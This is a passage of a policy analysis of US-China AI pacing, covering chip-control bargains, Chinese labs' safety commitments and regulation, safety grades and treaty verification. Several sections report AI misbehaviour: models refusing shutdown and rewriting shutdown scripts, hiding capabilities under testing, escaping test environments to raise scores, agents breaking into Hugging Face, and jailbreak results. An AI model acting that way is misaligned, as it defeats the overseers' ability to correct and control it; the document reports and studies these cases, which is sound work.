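China faces a similar problem, because a laboratory that slows down for six months can't get the time back, while an American president can restore the controls with a new rule. US policy on the H20 chip has already changed quickly. Beijing would therefore want the controls eased before its laboratories had slowed down much, while Washington would want to wait until it had seen some restraint. A single large exchange would force one of them to go first.

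Smaller exchanges would reduce what either side could lose. The governments could start with measures already in place, with Washington extending the 90-day grace period for existing data-centre customers by two months each time Beijing extends the minerals suspension by two months. Neither side would be promising anything about AI, and American companies could stockpile the minerals in the meantime, so China would also be giving up something it couldn't recover. But each side would learn whether the other kept short commitments with fixed dates.

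Rented compute could come next, because it is the only form of access Washington can take back. BIS could license a data centre in Malaysia to rent 2,000 advanced chips to a Chinese laboratory for three months, on condition that the laboratory let outsiders test the resulting model before release and kept its other training runs below an agreed size. At the rate used above, that is about enough compute for one training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. If the laboratory broke its promise, the operator could cut off its access the same day, and BIS would refuse the next licence. China would keep any model it had already trained, so Washington's loss would be limited to one run.

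Washington would like this arrangement because a foreign operator could shut down a Chinese company's training run and might be able to see much of it. Beijing might dislike it for the same reason, and the Ministry of State Security would surely object. Both governments could make the offer more attractive by limiting it to work that Beijing wants anyway and doesn't regard as secret, or by having American laboratories accept the same testing conditions. If China believed it, an American pledge not to shut down training runs over disputes about tariffs or Taiwan would also help.

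Physical chips would come only after several rounds had gone well. Washington could license them in batches of, for example, 10,000, each after a period in which both countries had kept to the limit. A training run of GPT-5's estimated size needs about twice that many chips for three months, so China wouldn't gain a frontier training site by breaking one promise. After ten batches, however, China would have the 100,000 chips from the earlier example and less reason to keep to the limit for an eleventh. Washington would have to keep something valuable in reserve, and the chips themselves might help if they came with a way to check how Chinese companies used them.

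American politics is now the more immediate obstacle. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records a hearing on 3 December at which the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, attacked the administration for allowing the sales. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January. Writing the controls into law would make them a more dependable source of the lead that Amodei wants, but the president could no longer relax them in return for a Chinese promise unless Congress left him an exception for a verified agreement.

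## How Chinese laboratories and regulators weigh safety against capability

If Beijing ever accepts a limit on AI, a few organisations will have to carry it out. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, a name the press still uses) are young companies that do little except build models. Alibaba develops its Qwen models alongside its online shopping and cloud businesses. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, builds its own models and tests other developers' models. Their promises, publications and releases so far give some idea of how they would treat a limit.

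### Promises of 2024 and 2025

Zhipu is the only one of the five that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to set thresholds for intolerable risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, so a leading Chinese company has already agreed, on paper, to pause under certain conditions.

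It hasn't said what the conditions are. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the Shanghai AI conference of July 2025, reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy. A year later Z.ai still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

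China's domestic commitments attracted more companies. An industry alliance issued them in December 2024, and Concordia AI (2025), a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, counted 17 companies that endorsed them, including DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw the Chinese companies' promises becoming more like those their Western competitors had made.

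In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, released a revised version of the AI safety commitments with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. The revision added promises to cooperate internationally and guard against frontier risks, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), and CAICT said it would follow up through disclosure and testing. DeepSeek did not join this second round, AI Frontiers reports. Signing is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the new promises can decline to sign.

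### A stopping rule in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in writing down when development should stop. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, along with the results of its own tests on Chinese and foreign models. It looks for seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

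For each danger, the laboratory sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory's guiding idea, which it calls the "AI-45° Law", is that capability and safety should advance roughly together, along the 45-degree line of a graph that plots one against the other.

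In the 2025 tests, no model crossed a red line, and none reached even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or deception. The laboratory wrote both the tests and the thresholds, and as a state-backed developer it had little to gain from announcing that Chinese models should be halted. But others can object to its thresholds because it published them, which DeepSeek and Moonshot have not done.

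Those results are also old. Concordia AI, which helped write the framework, runs a separate monitoring platform. In August 2026 it announced that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Part of the rise could come from a new version of the platform launched in July, but an increase is plausible because models' hacking skills had improved greatly in the year since the earlier results.

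### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2025 statement on superintelligence, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents available up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. The panel included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. The scoring scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

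| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F |
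| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies scored far below the three American leaders, but their average of 0.74 is close to the 0.77 average for Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. All six failed on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, and even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+.

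The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with some safety research and some preparation for incidents. But they thought both companies' ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own efforts. They described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

The index rewards companies for explaining their practices, but those companies are not always the more careful ones. Its indicators include whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A Chinese company that tests carefully but shows the results only to its regulator would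 score badly. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, so a long safety document doesn't guarantee restraint either.

Moonshot isn't in the index, but two government bodies, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, tested its Kimi K3 in July 2026. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so the results don't show whose safeguards are better.

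The two agencies published these findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's weights. Moonshot still released the weights. Concordia AI reports that by late October Moonshot had put some restrictions on using Kimi for cyber offence. Moonshot can't enforce these restrictions on copies that people have already downloaded.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models mostly measure capability. It concluded, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Its best-known safety results come from September 2025, when it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.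 Agents running on it were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and it presented the DeepSeek results partly as a reason to avoid Chinese models. Concordia AI also found a gap. It does not share CAISI's interest, though it depends on good relations with Chinese laboratories and officials. Its monitoring report for the third quarter of 2025 covered models from 15 developers, and only the Claude and GPT families scored above 80 on every test, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. On a test of honesty, only four models of any origin scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50.

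According to Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse had improved, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers can fairly easily train a model to refuse to help criminals and test whether it does, but it is much harder to find out whether a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being monitored.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Security partners vetted by the company helped evaluate the model during the delay. This is the clearest known case of a leading Chinese laboratory delaying a model for safety reasons. It came too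 late to count in the July index, which might otherwise have rated Z.ai slightly higher.

The company stood to gain from the announcement, though, because a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Z.ai, which had listed in Hong Kong in January, was planning a second share listing in Shanghai and claimed that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a leading cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills, so the warning may have exaggerated the model's rank, but a model at that level could still do a lot of damage.

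Z.ai's two-week delay had limited value as a safety measure. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and that this requirement remains in force. Defenders had time to repair some flaws during Z.ai's delay, but many organisations take longer than two weeks just to install an update. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could train the refusals out of the model.

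Z.ai delayed a release but not the work on its next model, so this wasn't pacing. American companies went further in 2026. Axios and Reuters reported that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Anthropic later put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Those companies had also had more alarming accidents. No Chinese laboratory is known to have stopped a training run over safety.

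Chinese developers have a serious safety argument for publishing model weights. Security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, while safeguards that don't distinguish investigators from attackers hinder both. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

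The argument is strongest when many hackers already have an equivalent tool, because withholding one more model then mostly hurts defenders. But if a model is the first of its kind that anyone can download, publishing it gives attackers something new, and the developer can't take it back if the judgement was wrong. China's cybersecurity standards committee acknowledges in its latest list of risks that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy.

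### What a company must show before it releases a model

Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must assess the service's security and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. The tests mostly cover what the model says. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 percent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked in the test.

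These rules make Chinese companies do a lot of safety work, but little of it concerns catastrophic risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT has observed that foreign safety tests tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. That may explain why Z.ai and Alibaba failed the index's risk assessment section yet beat Meta on current harms, a category that includes watermarks and privacy.

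The state does test for some other dangers. In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated one a controllable risk, three low and nine medium. The other two were presumably high. CAICT doesn't name the models in most of its tests. Companies may be more willing to take part if their models aren't named, but customers then can't tell which models to avoid.

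Official testing is slowly moving towards frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added them to the second version of its safety benchmark and that the standards committee has set up a working group on AI safety. Agents prompted much of this attention. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through China in March 2026, and several government agencies issued warnings about it.

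### From a possible future to a present danger

On 14 September 2026, the day the foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", the standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It prepared the text with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Work on the framework must have begun well before Amodei's essay, so it shows that Chinese regulators had been worrying about some of the same things independently of him.

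In the first version, from 2024, TC260 wrote that it couldn't rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle on preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the 2025 version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open models. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control as well as to prevent risks.

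TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that learn and improve themselves recursively. It calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of this progress exceed what people can foresee and control. Amodei's case for a speed limit starts from the same worry.

TC260 also describes incidents that have already happened, citing industry reports. Some models refused an order to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. Others noticed they were being tested and hid their capabilities. Some broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which is almost certainly a reference to the Hugging Face attack or something very like it. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, had called for particular vigilance about models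 that do this, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

The remedies mostly control what agents may do. The appendix on agents would give each one its own identity and only the access it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and cancel its credentials when it is retired. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean analysis, compares this to a personnel department that hires, authorises and dismisses staff. The article contrasts the Chinese approach, which regulates what AI does, with an American debate about how powerful models are.

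TC260's framework does not propose slowing AI development. The committee calls innovation and development the "first priority" and, on catastrophic risks, commits only to studying rules that countries might agree on. Among the security risks of AI itself, it lists the risk that some countries will use export controls to cut off chips and software. An American proposal to discuss the framework's risks would therefore cover the chip dispute as well.

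The framework has some authority because the regulator guided it, and committees like this one turn such texts into standards. It isn't a promise by the leadership and doesn't by itself bind companies. But a Chinese official who wanted to discuss recursive self-improvement with Washington could now cite a Chinese document on the subject without accepting Amodei's description of the problem.

### Could a rule stop a training run?

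No Chinese rule seems designed to limit the capability of models that laboratories train for their own use. The filing requirement applies when a company offers a service to the public, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to people in China. A laboratory could train a model far above the present frontier and use it privately to build the next one without ever having to file.

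TC260 asks companies to match their precautions to the level of risk, but it grades risk by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, not by training compute. A company therefore can't easily know before a training run whether the model will reach a higher risk level. The framework relies on companies to assess themselves, with third parties checking the results and regulators making spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same article, Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the Cyberspace Administration's technical centres, admitted that regular professional testing of safeguards and of hidden flaws in models still urgently needs work.

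Rules on agents are more likely to become binding soon. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has since begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could keep unsafe agents off the market, but it isn't clear whether it will apply to agents that a laboratory uses only for its own research, which matter most for recursive self-improvement.

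A general AI law could close these gaps, but China doesn't have one. The Straits Times reports that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, said in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. Experts had published drafts of their own by October. Research is an early stage in Chinese lawmaking, so a law is unlikely to pass in the next few months.

If China's leaders decided that a training run was dangerous, they could probably stop it with an informal order and might not need a law. In November 2020 regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. More recently, officials got China's biggest internet companies to limit their purchases of H200 chips, even though the companies badly wanted them.

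Officials would first have to know that the run was dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the Chinese agencies with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. It describes a similar problem in the United States, where no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluation or release decisions. Chinese officials have more power over their companies than American officials do, but for now they would have to rely on those companies to tell them when to intervene.

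### A DeepSeek researcher on the race

Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek, where he writes kernels, the low-level programs that get the most out of a chip. On 13 September 2026, after the company released V4.1-Flash, he published a personal essay about his work, which he loves and expects AI to take over within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), a ChinaTalk article, translates parts of the essay.

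Liu says he carries on anyway because, if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of a model, other companies' models would still advance and end his career in the same way. When everyone is so intent on destroying themselves, he writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," a view that an engineer in San Francisco could share.

Liu has a different idea of safety, however. He fears that a few companies will control the most advanced AI and leave everyone else with weak models. He trusts neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to prevent this, and he compares Anthropic's control of such AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang rightly calls the comparison abhorrent. Liu worries about AI but works at a laboratory with a failing safety grade because he thinks cheap, open models protect against that concentration of control.

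The essay spread widely, and Chinese news outlets covered it sympathetically. Commenters in China's online tech communities mostly agreed with Liu, and some called talk of major AI risks alarmist. DeepSeek didn't endorse the post, but five days later it hadn't asked him to take it down. Liu speaks for himself, and people who write angry comments aren't a fair sample of Chinese engineers. Still, Zhang interprets the reaction as coming from a group that used to feel close to its American colleagues and now concludes that they are driven by hostility to China.

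Liu's stated reason for racing is that others do, so a limit that verifiably applied to everyone would remove it. But he would probably fear a slowdown that left Anthropic in front more than any other outcome, and engineers who think like him would have little reason to report a laboratory that was cheating.

### Learning from American models

American officials and companies say that Chinese laboratories owe part of their progress to distillation. Typically, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records its answers and sometimes its reasoning, and trains another model to reproduce them. This is much cheaper than discovering by trial and error what a good answer looks like. Companies routinely and legitimately use distillation to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms, often through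 many accounts that hide who is asking.

The White House made the accusation in a memo in the spring of 2026. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an industrial-scale distillation attack, according to a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. On 8 September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory, which China's commerce ministry dismissed as groundless. The ministry's defence that many AI companies use the technique is a better response to the word "malicious" than to the charge of using disguised accounts.

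Outsiders can't easily judge how much distillation took place, because the American companies hold the account records and gain if Washington restricts their competitors. It is very plausible that there was a lot, because the method works and Chinese laboratories are short of the compute needed to do without it.

If the accusation is true, it weakens a common American argument against slowing down, that China would race far ahead. A laboratory that learns from American models will learn less when those models improve more slowly, so the people who think China depends most on distillation have the least reason to fear this outcome. If Beijing's denial is true, Chinese progress is more independent, and an American slowdown would restrain it less.

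ChinaTalk's estimates of the lag imply that following American laboratories saves Chinese ones about seven months. That saving includes everything they learn from published research and proven techniques, so distillation alone saves less time.

Chinese laboratories could still catch up if American ones slowed to half their present pace. If the Chinese laboratories started six and a half months behind and kept up their full pace, they would draw level in 13 months. If the loss of new examples to copy slowed them by a quarter, it would take 26 months. They would stay behind indefinitely only if they slowed as much as the Americans did. The last part of the gap would probably take longest to close, because a laboratory that has nearly caught up has little left to copy and must do more of its own research.

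How American companies slow down also affects how well Chinese laboratories can keep up. If the companies develop models more slowly but keep releasing them, Chinese laboratories can continue learning from the best ones. If they continue development but keep their newest models private, as Anthropic has partly begun to do, Chinese laboratories immediately lose the chance to learn from those models. Withholding models would therefore preserve the American lead better than slowing development, but it would give safety researchers less time.

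Distillation creates its own safety problems. A developer that copies a model's programming skill doesn't automatically copy its safeguards, many of which are separate filters on the original company's servers. The developer has to rebuild them. A company that saves months this way may also reach a dangerous capability with less experience of how such models fail.

### Do Chinese laboratories care less about safety?

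Chinese laboratories publish less about catastrophic risks and test less for them, at least in public. But the index scores suggest that this isn't specific to China, because Meta, xAI and Mistral score about as badly on average. Companies that are trying to catch up seem to spend less on safety wherever they are.

Scarce compute is not a strong reason to skip safety tests, because they can use far less compute than training. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, each of the ten attempts at the network attack could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model of Kimi K2.5's design, with 32 billion active parameters, needs about 64 billion operations for each token, so the whole test would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5 is about 90,000 times as large. Even if the test needed ten times as many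 operations, a laboratory could run hundreds of such tests with a small fraction of the compute it uses for training.

The chip shortage affects safety research that requires training models repeatedly, and the availability of people who could otherwise make scarce chips go further. It also makes open weights more attractive, because a company without enough chips to serve the whole world can still win users by letting others run its models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry building around its shortage of compute, partly through open models.

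Commercial pressure probably explains more. When OpenClaw became popular in March, every major Chinese technology company launched its own version within days, according to CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank. That is too little time to test an agent properly. Z.ai has shareholders to satisfy and was worth about $7 billion when it went public, CAISI notes, a tiny fraction of the value of the leading American companies. A company of that size could lose its place in the market if it held a model back for several months, especially when dozens of domestic competitors would not wait.

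The state sends companies mixed signals. The latest Five-Year Plan puts AI at the top of its list of frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing, and companies know that officials want progress. Yet one of China's seven most senior leaders warned at Davos in January 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI, and Xi has repeatedly called for human control. In practice, a company that fails a content test can have its product kept off the market, but it faces no obvious consequence for skipping a test for biological weapons.

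Regulators check whether models discuss forbidden subjects, so Chinese laboratories have built systems to prevent it. This suggests they would also test for dangerous capabilities if the Cyberspace Administration made it a condition of filing. Most of the necessary tests already exist at CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Such a requirement would also give Beijing something concrete to exchange when it next discusses testing methods with Washington. However, the requirement would apply only at the end of development, so a company could keep training a model it never planned to release without facing this check.

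## How a limit on AI development could be checked and enforced

To enforce a limit on training as well as on releases, each government would need to know where the other's advanced chips are and what they are used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for this purpose, which the United States and China would lead.

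They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want to stop work towards superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades, which goes far beyond Amodei's pacing. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this. Their draft is still useful for judging milder limits, because those would need many of the same checks.

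### A limit below today's models

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times that many operations to train and GPT-5 took 66 times that many, so neither country could train another model on that scale. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval, and smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The draft limits compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

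Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Laboratories couldn't work on making general-purpose models more capable, developing more efficient AI chips, or finding ways to spread a training run over many small sites. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and it is hard to enforce against small groups whose research needs little equipment.

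### What China would have to show

Beijing would first hand over a list of its chip clusters, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. The list would include military and intelligence computers above the size limit, although foreign inspectors might get less access to those. It would also include smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. The serial numbers could help Washington trace the dealers, so Washington would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for chips declared in time.

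For each training run that needed approval, a Chinese laboratory would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing, so either country could block it. American officials could also interview Chinese researchers, with Chinese officials watching.

American companies would have to accept the same inspections from China. Chinese inspectors couldn't take files away, but they could remember useful ideas. American companies might lose more this way than Chinese companies would, because their methods are worth more to a rival that is behind.

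Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories too. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which international inspectors visit even though Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Penalties that the accused could block

Penalties would start with extra monitoring and the surrender of chips, followed by sanctions. As a last resort, a country could sabotage a forbidden project by hacking it, seize its chips, or destroy them by military force. The other members would promise not to treat these actions as aggression.

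If the United States or China were accused of a violation, it could block most of the milder steps, because the treaty's governing council would at first consist of those two countries and could act only if both agreed. China could, for example, veto a US request for a surprise inspection of a Chinese warehouse. If the council approved an inspection, the country would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

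A veto would look suspicious, and Washington could then act alone if it had "credible evidence" of a violation. The council would review that action afterwards, but Washington could veto any finding against itself. Enforcement between the two superpowers would therefore depend mostly on what each was prepared to do to the other.

A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to do this willingly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the two powers could install switches that let each disable the other's chips, or keep important data centres in third countries.

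### The tools that AI employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder points out that the letter asks only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The letter doesn't mention China or any particular check.

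*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the employees' open letter, while Meta declined to comment. Only a small minority of the companies' staff signed, including about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees and 2 percent of Google's, according to a count quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, though many signatories were senior. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that coordination could begin with just the United States and China. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

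The signatories say that the world lacks the tools to pace AI, while MIRI's researchers believed in November 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. Both could be right, because it is easier to check that work has stopped than that it has slowed. Inspectors enforcing a stop could switch off any chips they can't monitor. Under a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, models would keep running, and inspectors would have to check that they weren't being used for forbidden AI research.

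Amodei's speed limit most needs a way to check that existing models aren't doing AI research, and that check is among the least developed. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to rule out such research than to check that nobody is training a new model. They weren't very worried about this in August 2025, when models didn't seem good enough at research for it to matter. By July 2026, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to the letter.

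Governments could build up to the harder checks gradually. Scher and colleagues sketch one sequence in which the two countries first set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential lists of data centres once a year and notify each other of large training runs, and only then test inspections. The incident channel of September 2026 is an early step of this kind, but neither government has promised to notify the other of training runs.

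### Finding the chips

Sales records are the natural starting point for counting AI chips. Chipmakers, distributors and server companies know whom they supplied, and inspectors could compare their records with what each country declares. Inspectors would need access to these records more than new technology. That access would reveal companies' customers, including military ones, and the records would not cover black-market sales. The United States would also have to rely on Huawei's records for chips made and sold inside China.

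Satellites can check large sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and more for cooling. Its substations and waste heat are visible from above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining infrared images with inspections of suspicious buildings. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use about as much power and could hide a data centre.

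These methods can be used today, but a site with 1,000 chips needs less than a megawatt before cooling and could pass for an ordinary business. Electricity records would also reveal something about a country's factories and military bases. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that mixing old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds, makes it hard to infer what a data centre contains.

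The size of the smallest cluster that inspectors must find depends on the limit. The times below assume that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an optimistic rate that Scher and colleagues use. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the times would be two and a half times as long.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Most useful ways to find them from abroad |
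|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Sales records, whistleblowers |

The low limit that MIRI's researchers want for safety is much harder to check than a high one. A cluster of a thousand smuggled chips could exceed it in less than two weeks. If a pacing agreement instead capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, the same cluster would need three years to exceed the cap. Inspectors could then concentrate on sites large enough to spot by satellite. But both countries could keep training models as large as GPT-5, which the MIRI draft is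 meant to prevent.

A determined cheat could split a training run across many small, linked sites. This is difficult with current methods because chips have to exchange large amounts of data during training, but research could remove that obstacle. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could still work when development is spread over small clusters.

Counting chips would not detect progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued despite the research ban, in just over four years a run of 10²² operations could match one of 10²⁴ today. A laboratory could then build a model equivalent to a banned one without having to report the run. The limits would have to keep falling, and they might eventually cover computers that ordinary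 people own.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips to help prevent training while letting a company continue to serve its customers. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections than using one to answer questions. This partly answers R Street's objection that outsiders can't tell permitted work from forbidden work. The limit would be less reliable against forms of training in which a model spends most of its time attempting tasks, and new methods could get round it.

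Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare what the chips had been doing, then repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results matched. They might need the model, the code and some customer data to do this. They could repeat the work inside the data centre, on equipment that both sides had examined, but each side would worry about what the other's equipment recorded.

Inspectors would need to make fewer visits if chips kept secure records of their own use. In 2025 Scher and colleagues expected that records able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might be ready within months, and companies might be able to add more secure versions to existing chips in a year or two if inspectors already knew where the chips were. A software update could add simple location tracking sooner, but a smuggler could refuse to install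 it. The records might also expose a chip's workload, and China would be wary of any American mechanism that could turn its chips off.

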